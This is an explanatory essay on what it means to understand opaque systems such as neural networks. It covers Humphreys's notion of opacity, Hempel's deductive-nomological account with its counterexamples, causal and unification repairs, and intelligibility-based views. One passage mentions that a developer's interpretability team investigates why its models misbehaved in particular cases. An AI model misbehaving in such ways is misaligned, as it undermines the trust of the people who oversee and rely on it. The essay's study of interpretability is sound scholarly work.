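# What counts as understanding an opaque system: explanation, intelligibility and the limits of deductive accounts

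## How can a system be opaque when every part of it can be read?

An opaque system is one whose behaviour people cannot follow, even when they have a full record of its parts and steps. The standard example is an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots, image recognisers and protein-structure predictors. Someone with a network's file can read every number in it, record every intermediate result while it runs, and repeat the run exactly, but may still have no idea why it gave a particular output. Philosophers of science have argued about what an explanation is since the 1940s, but mostly with the natural sciences in mind, where, unlike with neural networks, a lack of understanding usually goes together with missing observations.

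Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a researcher who studies a network to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can measure and move every atom at will. It is far from obvious that this would enable the physicist to explain a thunderstorm.

### What a neural network is

The basic unit of a neural network is the artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is (2 × 0.5) + (1 × −3) = −2. A common function turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron's output, called its activation, is 0. If the second input were 0, the activation would be 1. Once a network is trained, its weights stay fixed, while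 its activations vary with the input.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output layer holds the result, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. Between them are the hidden layers, which anyone with the file can read like the others. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the usual convention that a network with more than one hidden layer counts as "deep". A typical network has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, according to Buijsman and Durán (2024) in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. A schoolchild could do the arithmetic for any one neuron, but the whole network is hard to understand because there are so many neurons and each one's output feeds into the next layer.

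Engineers do not choose a neural network's weights themselves. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes supervised learning, in which engineers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as photographs of animals with their names, and choose a measure of error. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these examples. Afterwards the engineers test the network on examples they had held back, and if it does well on those too, it generalises. People decide on the data, the layout of the layers and the procedure, but according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they do not design the specific behaviours that result.

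A neural network differs from older software in that nobody had a reason for the value of any particular weight. A weight of 0.0173 is only the result of many small adjustments that lowered an error. If a control program contains the line "close the valve above 90 degrees", somebody had a reason for the 90, and a colleague can ask what it was.

Once training stops, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so the same input gives the same output. A chatbot can still answer the same question differently on different days because the network computes only a list of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, and a separate step picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If the random picks are held fixed, the answer repeats, apart from tiny rounding differences that the hardware can introduce, so chance does not explain why these systems are hard to understand.

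### Predicting, knowing, explaining and understanding

In the philosophy of science, the explanandum is the statement of what is to be explained, and the explanans is the statement, or set of statements, that explains it. In Räz's example, "the window shattered" is the explanandum, and "someone threw a rock at it" is a possible explanans.

Suppose a bank uses a network to sort loan applications, and the network outputs "reject" for one applicant. An employee who runs a copy of the network on the application beforehand can predict that output with certainty, and the applicant learns of it from a letter. Neither has an explanation, because neither has an explanans, an answer to the question of why this application led to "reject". If a consultant then supplies a correct explanation that is forty thousand pages long, the bank has an explanation, or at least something that looks like one, but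 perhaps nobody there understands the rejection any better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following several philosophers, hold that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Much of the dispute about explanation is over how much weight to put on "grasp".

Of these, prediction is the easiest to mistake for something more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle. Its record may give good grounds for believing its outputs, but it offers no reasons based on the subject matter. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein, is accurate for almost all proteins. Yet Buijsman and Durán cite Perrakis and Sixma, who point out that it can accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, a fold that would never exist in nature on its own or without the haem group. The network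 gives the result of folding but not the energetics that cause it.

That example concerns what scientists can learn about proteins by using a network. Räz distinguishes this understanding *with* a model from understanding *of* the model. The puzzle about opacity concerns understanding the network itself.

### Humphreys's definition of opacity

Most of the later literature starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to the agent. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader may need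 a step that another finds too trivial to count.

Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise the water's turbulence or temperature in it. The example is a good one, but it does not fit the definition neatly, because the definition is about elements that the agent does not know. Weinberg's reader could look up any molecule on the tape but would lack a way to see the temperature in all those positions and speeds.

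Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises the same problem. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, knowing what it does, or knowing that its result is correct, and it is also unclear which elements are relevant. Beisbart sets up a dilemma. If we divide a simulation into a few big pieces, such as the state of the climate at each date, a scientist can know their outcomes well enough, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each of them matters, so an agent who does not know them all may still know everything relevant, and the simulation may again not be opaque.

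The dilemma carries over to networks. The individual multiplications can be inspected, but most are of no interest on their own. If the relevant elements are instead larger patterns of activity that carry the computation, nobody may know what these are, even when every multiplication can be read. Beisbart avoids counting elements by defining a method as opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This comes closer to what people usually mean when they call a network opaque. But anyone who adopts this definition needs an account of understanding before they can say how opaque a method is, whereas Humphreys's definition mentions only knowledge.

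*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys later used a more specific term for deep networks, "representational opacity". The idea, which Humphreys had developed earlier with Ramón Alvarado, is that some patterns inside these systems "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", so a person could see one and have no word for it. A well-known case is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, now disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which calls the old examples errors. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the essay, the new reading is that the neuron responds to a V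 shape that cats and cars share. If that is right, this particular representation could always have been described in human words, and people had been trying the wrong ones.

### Opacity when nothing is secret

People use "black box" for two situations that call for different remedies. A lender may refuse to publish its scoring formula, even though the formula might have only four terms and be easy for an outsider to understand. A large neural network can remain baffling even after its owner has published everything. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Cynthia Rudin's distinction between proprietary models, which are black boxes to people without access, and models complex enough to be black boxes to everyone, including their makers. It also cites Jenna Burrell's longer list, which adds technical illiteracy to secrecy and complexity. Disclosure addresses secrecy and teaching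 addresses illiteracy, but neither does much to make a complex model understandable.

The clearest evidence that secrecy is not the main problem comes from developers who can inspect every part of their own models. Anthropic has all the weights of its Claude models, yet its interpretability team spends a growing share of its effort investigating why those models misbehaved in particular cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this work "forensic investigation" and "root-cause analysis". For years the team's main aim was to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but it has moved towards work that can help with safety within months.

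Training can also be read in full. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers who have the learning algorithm, its settings, the data and the source code have a complete representation of how the weights change. They can still lack pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to recognise roughly what will follow from the assumptions without doing the exact calculation, and to intervene successfully. The paper's example is the choice of starting weights. The outcome of training can be sensitive to this choice, so a researcher may know every starting value exactly and still need to run the training to learn the result.

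Humphreys's essential opacity depends on the nature of the agent, so the remaining opacity could be due to the limits of human memory and patience. But Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that in at least some cases in simulation and machine learning, opacity does not arise from the agent's limitations at all.

### One output or the whole network

Someone who asks for an explanation of the network may want to know why it produced a single output, such as "reject" for a particular application. Or they may want an explanation of its behaviour over all its inputs, that is, of the whole function that training produced. Räz treats these as different things to explain and adds that what explains one may not explain the other.

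A correct explanation of one decision can leave out part of the rule that the system follows. Suppose a bank's network in effect rejects anyone whose income is below 30,000 or whose postcode starts with 9. For an applicant who earns 20,000 and whose postcode starts with 4, "the income is below 30,000" correctly explains the rejection but leaves out the postcode condition. Even a thousand such explanations, all for low earners, would not reveal that the network also rejects high earners whose postcodes start with 9.

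Requests about a single output can also differ in scope. Räz distinguishes three questions, from widest to narrowest: why a person got this result, why they got this result rather than the other one, and which similar inputs would have led to the other result. An applicant who learns that an income of 30,000 would have been enough knows what to change but very little about the network.

Explaining the whole function is harder, partly because nobody can check every input. Even a tiny image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 237 digits. But people often need an explanation of the whole function, because networks can fail outside the range of their training examples. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its test data but lost that accuracy once sea-surface temperatures rose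 more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in training. A correct explanation of one of its good predictions might not have revealed this weakness.

Researchers disagree about how much of current networks remains opaque. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he found that only about 2 to 4% of what he examined at the level of neurons was not yet understood. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. These figures can hardly measure the same quantity. Identifying what a neuron responds to is different from explaining how billions of weights together produce an answer, and another audit could not settle which of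 these counts as understanding.

On the deductive-nomological account of explanation, someone has explained a phenomenon once they have correctly deduced a statement of it from true premises that include at least one law. Epistemic accounts also require that the explanation enable the person who receives it to understand the phenomenon.

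## What does the deductive account require, and where does it fail?

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the deductive-nomological (DN) account its standard form. "Nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. They found the idea in earlier writers, including John Stuart Mill, but stated it precisely enough for others to criticize.

On this account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is the explanandum, E. Its premises, the explanans, include general laws, L₁ to Lₙ, and usually statements of the particular conditions in which the event took place, C₁ to Cₖ.

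Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises, which is odd, since mercury expands when it gets warmer. Laid out in the schema, the explanation looks like this:

- C₁: The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- C₂: Someone has just plunged it into hot water.
- L₁: Glass expands when it gets warmer.
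- L₂: Mercury also expands when it gets warmer, and considerably more than glass does.
- L₃: Glass conducts heat slowly.
- E: The mercury drops briefly and then rises.

C₁, C₂ and L₃ imply that the glass warms before the mercury does. By L₁, the space inside the tube then grows while the mercury's volume stays the same, so the mercury's surface sinks. Once the heat reaches the mercury, L₂ implies that the mercury expands more than the tube and rises. A strict deduction would need figures for the expansion and the shape of the tube, but it is clear how to supply them.

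### The four conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim lay down four conditions for an adequate explanation:

1. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans must contain at least one general law, and the deduction must need it.
3. The explanans must have empirical content, meaning that an experiment or observation could in principle test it.
4. The statements in the explanans must be true.

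The second condition rules out arguments such as "the soap bubbles grew and then shrank, therefore they grew", which is valid but explains nothing. The third condition follows from the first, because premises that entail an observable event have at least one testable consequence. Hempel and Oppenheim list it anyway because some supposed explanations, such as the appeal to a "vital force" in living things, violate it.

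Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition is that the explanans must be true. They considered requiring only that the evidence support it well. But then an account that later evidence refuted would have been a correct explanation at first and later stopped being one. We would normally say that it was never correct, though people had good reason to think it was.

Few everyday explanations look like the schema. Someone who says that the butter melted because it was in a hot pan mentions no law. Hempel regarded this as a harmless abbreviation, since anyone could fill in the missing premises. Michael Scriven thought such explanations were complete without laws. If your knee catches the table and the ink bottle falls over and ruins the carpet, he argued, you know exactly why the carpet is stained, and so would a cave-dweller who knew no physics. Hempel replied, as Hu (2021) recounts in *Hempel on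 scientific understanding*, that the speaker tacitly claims that *there are* laws connecting the knock with the stain, even if the speaker cannot state them. But Hu points out that being able to rephrase an explanation with laws in it does not show that the laws make it good.

### Why Hempel set the listener aside

In his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel argues that a deduction explains an event by showing that it "was to be expected", given the laws and the circumstances, and that in this sense it enables us to understand why the event occurred. He takes an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that soap bubbles grew out from under upturned glasses and then shrank back. The hot glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as it warmed and contracted as it cooled again with the glass. Anyone who knew this and the gas laws could have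 foreseen both movements.

Hempel and Oppenheim distinguish this kind of understanding from a feeling of familiarity. Many good explanations don't produce that feeling. The theory of relativity, for example, is much stranger to most people than the phenomena it explains. But a worthless explanation can produce it, as in an example they borrow from Edgar Zilsel about a town under long, heavy bombing. If we hear that the inhabitants' morale collapsed, we can put ourselves in their place and find this understandable, but we would find it just as understandable if we heard that they had become defiant.

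Hempel agreed that to explain something *to a person* is to make it intelligible to that person, but he assigned words like "comprehensible" to the psychological or pragmatic side of explanation, which he kept apart from its logic. He compared explanation to mathematical proof. A lecturer may skip steps for one class and spell them out for another, and some students may still be lost, but whether the argument is a proof depends only on whether the conclusion follows.

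An advantage of the DN account is that whether something counts as an explanation does not depend on its audience. An explanation of the tides that satisfies one audience and baffles another is still an explanation, and a false but comforting story does not become one because people like it. Two scientists who disagree about whether something has been explained can settle the matter by checking the premises and the deduction.

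Commentators still disagree about what Hempel thought of understanding. He seems to have held that understanding varies with a person's beliefs and abilities, that the quality of a scientific explanation does not, and that scientific explanation aims at understanding. According to Hu, J. D. Trout concludes that Hempel was inconsistent, while Henk de Regt concludes that Hempel did not really hold that explanation aims at understanding, because he equated scientific understanding with having a DN explanation. Hu proposes that a good explanation is one that would give understanding to *ideal* scientists, who can tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows and apply the laws elsewhere. This makes the three views consistent, though Hu admits that Hempel never said it. But an explanation that meets this standard may give actual people little understanding, because an ideal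 scientist could follow a derivation of any length.

### What counts as a law

A DN explanation needs a law, so the account is only as clear as its notion of a law. Suppose a basket contains only red apples. Then "every apple in this basket is now red" is true and has the general form of a law. But nobody would use it to explain why an apple taken from the basket is red, because it only summarizes a few particular facts, including the one we want to explain.

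Hempel and Oppenheim therefore required laws to be more than summaries of this kind. They could not require a law to cover infinitely many things, because they wanted "all robins' eggs are greenish-blue" to qualify, and there have presumably been only finitely many robins' eggs. They noted that we have to investigate the world to learn that the number of robins' eggs is finite, but we know that the number of apples is finite from the words "in this basket now" alone. They proposed that a fundamental law must not mention any particular object, even implicitly through a word such as "lunar". Kepler's laws, which are about our solar system, would still count as laws because they follow from fundamental ones.

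This is not enough, as Salmon shows in *The First Decade (1948-57)* with two sentences: no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium has a mass above 100,000 kilograms. Suppose both are true. Neither mentions a particular object, but only the uranium sentence states a law, because a few kilograms are enough to start a runaway chain reaction. The gold sentence is true only because nobody has made such a sphere.

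We can see the difference by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. If a sphere had a mass of 100,000 kilograms, it would not be made of enriched uranium, but it might well be made of gold. Salmon objects that this test is circular, because we usually decide which of these "would have" statements to accept by asking which generalisations are laws. Hempel himself wrote in 1965 that the problem of characterising laws had proved "highly recalcitrant".

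The account has a second gap, which Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote. Scientists explain laws as well as events, for instance when they derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws. But Kepler's laws can also be derived from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, which concerns the pressure of gases. That deduction is valid and uses only true laws, but it is useless as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say in general what makes Newton's laws deeper than the conjunction, so they restricted their formal definition to particular events. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, observes that Hempel's 1965 essay does not solve the problem either.

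### Arguments that meet the conditions but do not explain

From about 1958, critics published arguments that fit the schema but that hardly anyone would accept as explanations. The best known comes from Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole 15 metres tall stands on level ground, and the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of that angle, which is about 0.75. So the shadow is 20 metres long, and we have explained its length. But if we start with a 20-metre shadow and the sun at 37 degrees, the same law lets us deduce that the pole is 15 metres tall. This second argument is valid, needs the law, is testable and has true premises, so it meets all four conditions, but it doesn't explain the pole's height, because the shadow isn't why the pole is 15 metres tall.

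For another example, suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer falls sharply. The law and a sharp fall in the reading together entail a storm, so all four conditions are again met. But the fall in the reading does not explain the storm, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Salmon adds the case of sailors before Newton, who could deduce the tides from the position and phase of the moon, and so predict them very well, but had no idea why they occurred. These cases are especially awkward for Hempel and Oppenheim, who held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened.

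Two further examples have a different fault, in that they explain an outcome by citing something that made no difference to it. In the first, John Jones, a man, has taken his wife's birth control pills all year. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so Jones has not become pregnant. In the second, someone in a funny hat cast a spell on a sample of table salt, which was then placed in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the sample dissolved. Both arguments are valid and testable, and their premises are true if the "spell" was only some muttering and a wave of a wand.

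A defender can say that these two arguments fail the second condition because their generalisations are not real laws. Hu defends Hempel this way, arguing that the real law is that men do not become pregnant, and that the sentence about pills does not describe a pattern in nature.

 

The 1948 definition undermines this reply because it counts any true, fully general sentence that mentions no particular object as a fundamental law, and the sentence about pills seems to meet that standard. The sentence also passes the test of other circumstances, because if another man had taken the pills, he would not have become pregnant either.

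Hempel's bolder answer to cases like the flagpole was to accept deductions in both directions as explanations. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about 2 seconds to complete a full swing, by the formula t = 2π√(l/g), where l is the length and g the acceleration of free fall. One can deduce the time from the length or the length from the time. Hempel conceded that people more readily call the first deduction an explanation, but he thought this was because they wrongly assume that all explanations are causal. His answer is consistent, but it requires us to accept that the length of a shadow can explain the height of a pole, and few philosophers have been willing to.

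Bromberger proposed adding to the DN conditions. He argued that we ask "why?" when something departs from a general rule, and that the answer must cite whatever accounts for the departure. No pendulum swings with a period of 2 seconds unless it is 100 centimetres long, but a pendulum of that length may be hanging still. So on his account the length explains the period and not the other way round. According to Salmon, Paul Teller later showed that the proposal fails even for the cases it was meant to cover. Salmon still credits Bromberger with seeing that an explanation has to cite something that made a difference.

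### The result of 1961

Hempel and Oppenheim also defined explanation formally in symbolic logic, and they noticed a problem with their definition. Suppose the law is that all metals conduct heat, and the particular premise is: "If it is true that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat if it is metal, then Mount Everest is snow-capped." The law entails the first half of the premise, so the two together entail that Everest is snow-capped. The premise is true only because standard logic treats any "if … then" statement with a true second half as true. To exclude such arguments, Hempel and Oppenheim required that some possible evidence, compatible with the theory in the explanans, would establish the particular premise without also establishing the explanandum.

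In 1961 Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a way round it. In Salmon's version, we start from the theory that everyone is imperfect and try to explain the fact that Hempel is male. The argument has two premises:

- For any people x and y, either x is imperfect or, if y is a philosopher, y is male.
- If Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male.

The first premise follows from the theory that everyone is imperfect. If Quine is imperfect, the second premise entails that Hempel is male. If Quine is perfect, the first premise entails that Hempel is male if he is a philosopher, and the second entails that he is male if he is not a philosopher. Hempel is therefore male in every case, and the theory that everyone is imperfect has helped to "explain" why.

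The added requirement does not block this. Discovering that Quine is perfect and Hempel is a philosopher would establish the second premise but would not, by itself, establish that Hempel is male. That discovery would contradict the theory that everyone is imperfect, but it is compatible with the weaker first premise, which is the only theory the argument uses. In this way, a consequence of almost any true theory can "explain" almost any fact.

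To avoid the problem, Kaplan proposed a new definition in *Explanation Revisited* (1961), and Jaegwon Kim proposed another in 1963. Salmon may be too generous in regarding the problem as a technical defect that tinkering could repair, since *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) showed that a very similar trick defeats Kim's version. The defect resembles the one in the salt example. A valid deduction can contain material irrelevant to its conclusion, so validity alone cannot guarantee that an explanation is relevant.

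### Three repairs

Salmon gave up the idea that explanations are arguments. He later held that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes that led to it and the points at which they interacted. This account is ontic, meaning that the real causes or mechanisms are the explanation, whether or not anyone grasps them. Salmon distinguished causal processes from mere sequences by whether they can carry a mark. A moving car that scrapes a wall carries the scratch with it. When the car's shadow passes over a bump, it changes shape but recovers at once, so the moving shadow is not a causal process. The account also handles the flagpole case, because the pole blocks the light and the shadow does nothing to the pole.

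But Salmon's account has trouble separating relevant factors from irrelevant ones. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that when a chalked cue strikes a billiard ball, which then strikes another, the cue passes on both momentum and a little blue chalk. Both travel along the same causal processes, and the chalk qualifies as a mark, but only the momentum explains why the second ball moves. Jones's pills raise the same problem, since they do have effects in his body.

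Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are arguments, but held that science explains by using a small number of argument patterns repeatedly to derive many conclusions. On this view, a derivation explains only if it belongs to the set that does this best. We already explain the sizes of objects by how they came about, for example by saying that a workshop made the pole to a certain length. Deriving sizes from shadows as well would require an extra pattern, which would be of no use for objects in the dark. Similarly, we don't need a special pattern for salt under a spell, because the pattern for all table salt already covers it.

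Eric Barnes objected that this gives the right direction of explanation only when the two directions differ in how much they unify, which they don't always do in Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers can derive an eclipse equally well from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a month before it or a month after it. The two patterns of derivation seem to unify the same range of facts, but we would say that only the earlier positions explain the eclipse.

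Causal accounts have multiplied since about 1990, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers only these. James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) relies on interventions. An intervention changes one factor in such a way that any effect on the outcome must come through that factor. For Woodward, an explanation must help answer what-if questions about how the outcome would differ if some factor were changed.

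This handles all the examples. Cutting a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. Jones still doesn't become pregnant if we take away his pills, and the salt dissolves with or without the spell.

Critics reply that intervention is itself a causal notion, so Woodward cannot use it to define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but holds that the account is still informative because it connects causal claims with experiments. A more serious limit is that some explanations seem not to be causal. A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 3 does not divide 23, and no intervention could change that. Räz notes that despite decades of work, no theory of explanation has won general agreement. Still,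 Woodward's test handles direction and relevance in causal cases better than the other two.

### The missing receiver

None of the counterexamples depends on who receives the explanation. The argument from the shadow runs in the wrong direction, and the argument from the pills relies on an irrelevant fact. Every listener follows both arguments, which is why they work so well as counterexamples, but following them does not fix either flaw.

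The repairs restrict what an explanation cites or how it fits with others, but not its length or readability. Suppose the consultant's forty-thousand-page explanation of the rejected loan contains only true premises and valid steps, runs from causes to effects, and mentions only what made a difference. It would satisfy Hempel's four conditions and Woodward's test. Salmon's causal processes exist whether or not anyone traces them. Kitcher asks for few patterns, but a derivation can repeat them a billion times. Woodward also holds that information must be accessible to people to explain anything to them, but his test of interventions does not include this requirement.

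Hempel goes further by comparing explanation with mathematical proof. On his view, the forty thousand pages are the complete explanation, and the two-line version that the bank's staff can follow is an abbreviation of it. The flagpole and birth control pill counterexamples don't show that the bank is still missing something. Anyone who thinks so has to argue about what explanations are for, as Michael Friedman and Bas van Fraassen began to do in the 1970s.

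## What do accounts based on understanding require of the receiver?

Philosophers use "epistemic" in two ways. In 1984 Salmon classed Hempel's theory of explanation as "epistemic" because it treats explanations as arguments, which give someone who knows the premises a reason to expect the event. In that usage, a theory can be epistemic even if it counts a deduction too long for any human to read as an explanation. Here an "epistemic account" is a view on which an explanation must enable its receiver to understand, so Hempel's is not one.

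Salmon's own account was ontic. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, quotes his claim that causal mechanisms themselves "explain how the world works". Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, defends a similar view. He points out that we say a teacher explains the electrical signal of a nerve cell, that a mathematical model explains it, and that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. He treats the last use as basic. On his view, the ions explained the signal long before anyone had heard of ions, and the teacher and the model succeed only if they describe what the ions do.

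This disagreement is partly about words. Someone with an ontic account can agree that textbooks should be readable as a matter of good teaching, but not that the consultant's forty-thousand-page explanation of the rejected loan is a worse *explanation* because nobody at the bank can follow it. Trout notes that even Salmon wrote that we must "expose" the world's inner workings to understand it, and exposing something normally requires someone who can take it in.

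### Fewer facts to take for granted

In 1974 Michael Friedman challenged philosophers to show how explanations produce understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) states the complaint that a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation gives us grounds for expecting something, but we can have such grounds without understanding, as when we work out a flagpole's height from its shadow.

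Friedman's example was the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, physicists had to accept several regularities as separate facts. One was Boyle's law, that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Another was Graham's law, that light gases escape through a small hole faster than heavy ones. The kinetic theory treats a gas as a swarm of molecules that obey the ordinary laws of mechanics, and both regularities follow from it. Physicists still have to accept the laws of mechanics without explanation, but they already accepted those for planets and billiard balls. They now have fewer independent facts to take for granted, and for Friedman this reduction gives us understanding.

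The difficulty is how to count laws, since anyone can join Boyle's law to Graham's law with an "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman tried to prevent this by counting a law as one only if it does not split into parts that we could have separate grounds for accepting. Kitcher replied in 1976 that this excludes good explanations. For example, physicists use a gas law and the conservation of energy to derive how an insulated gas loses pressure as it expands, and we have separate grounds for accepting those two laws. Kitcher's theory of argument patterns was an attempt to improve on Friedman's account.

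Friedman's account requires little of the individual. He wanted understanding to be objective and located it in accepted science as a whole. A student presumably shares in this understanding only by seeing that Boyle's law follows from the motion of molecules, but Friedman does not say what seeing this involves.

### Answers to why-questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argues that explanation depends on the person who asks for it. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different why-questions. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam ate it rather than Eve, or why he ate an apple rather than a pear. Context supplies these alternatives, which van Fraassen calls the contrast class. It also determines what kind of factor is relevant. When a driver dies in a car crash, a doctor who asks why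 may want to hear about blood loss, while a road engineer may want to hear about the bend in the road.

Van Fraassen used this idea to reconsider the flagpole case. In his story, a man builds a tower just tall enough that at every sunset its shadow reaches the terrace where he first declared his love. If a visitor asks why the tower is so tall, someone who knows the story may well cite the length of the shadow. The usual reply is that the builder's *wish* for such a shadow explains the height, and the wish came before the tower.

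Kitcher and Salmon raised a more damaging objection in 1987. If context can make any kind of factor relevant, then the positions of the planets at John F. Kennedy's birth explain why he died on the day he did, provided the person asking wants an astrological explanation. Van Fraassen needs some limit on relevance that does not come from the asker.

Van Fraassen's account is probably not fully epistemic either. The receiver contributes a question and some background beliefs, and a correct answer to a different question does not help them. For example, an applicant who asks why the bank rejected her but accepted her brother gains nothing from learning why banks check incomes. But van Fraassen does not require her to be able to do anything with the answer.

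### Seeing what follows without calculating

In a 2005 paper, the Dutch philosophers of physics Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks made the receiver's abilities central to understanding. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) set out de Regt and Dieks's two linked criteria in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it, and a theory T is intelligible to them, in a given context, if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". In a 2017 book, de Regt added that the explanation must also fit the evidence and not contradict itself.

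*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima 2025) repeats one of de Regt's examples, Ludwig Boltzmann's reasoning about gases. Suppose we heat a sealed steel vessel full of gas. According to the kinetic theory, the molecules fly about freely and bounce off the walls. Each bounce pushes the wall slightly, and the pressure is the combined effect of these pushes. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster. A faster molecule hits the wall harder and crosses the vessel in less time, so it also hits more often. Since the vessel is rigid and sealed, the distance between the walls and the number of molecules stay the same. So the pressure must rise.

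We can reach this conclusion without numbers, and we can draw others from the same picture. Pumping in more gas adds bounces, so the pressure rises. If the gas pushes out a piston while we keep its temperature constant, the molecules have further to travel between bounces, so the pressure falls.

The exact calculation follows the same route. Eastern Illinois University's *Kinetic Theory of Gases* simplifies the vessel to a cube with edge L, in which a third of the N molecules, each of mass m, move back and forth between one pair of walls at speed v. A bounce changes a molecule's momentum by 2mv, and the molecule returns to the same wall after a time of 2L/v. Dividing the change by the time gives its average push on the wall, mv²/L. Multiplying by N/3 molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure P. Since the volume V is L³, the result is:

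PV = ⅓Nmv²

The speed appears twice in this formula, once because faster molecules hit harder and once because they hit more often, so doubling the speed quadruples the pressure. One student can copy out the derivation without an error and never notice this, while another sees it immediately but cannot remember where the ⅓ comes from. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, the theory is intelligible to the second student. It might still be intelligible to the first in some other way. Lawler points out in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* that de Regt presents the criterion only as a sufficient condition, so failing it does not show that the theory is unintelligible to someone.

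Scientists differ in what helps them reason like this. Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding something in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted theories he could visualise. De Regt and Dieks regard mechanical models, visualisation and unification as tools, each of which suits some scientists and some theories. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that good data visualisation can make a model more intelligible, and presents this view as complementary to the view that understanding is a kind of compression.

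The criterion may be too permissive, though. Somebody who has never heard of molecules and knows only that the pressure of a sealed gas rises with its temperature can also predict the flame's effect without calculating. Lawler notes that the criterion commits de Regt to the controversial claim that citing a correlation can provide understanding. The molecular theory does better than the correlation because it also covers the piston and the extra gas, but the criterion sets no minimum number of consequences that a person has to recognise.

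### Why perfect predictions are not enough

De Regt and Dieks ask us to imagine an oracle whose predictions are always true. In Krenn and colleagues' version, it correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment in particle physics, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. It would revolutionise science and technology, but they think scientists would not be satisfied without also grasping how the predictions come about.

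Suppose the gas in the steel vessel starts at 27 °C and a pressure of 1 atmosphere, and we ask the oracle what the pressure will be at 327 °C. It correctly answers "2 atmospheres". We cannot tell from this answer whether the result would be different for a vessel twice as large with twice as much gas in it. We can ask about that vessel and a hundred others, but each new case needs a new question. Someone who spotted a pattern in the hundred answers and started to predict the next one would have begun to understand gases, but only by working out something the oracle had not provided.

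Krenn and colleagues make a similar point about batteries. A machine's discovery of the best possible material for storing energy might transform the industry, but they would not call it understanding unless chemists could use the principles behind it in other contexts without computation.

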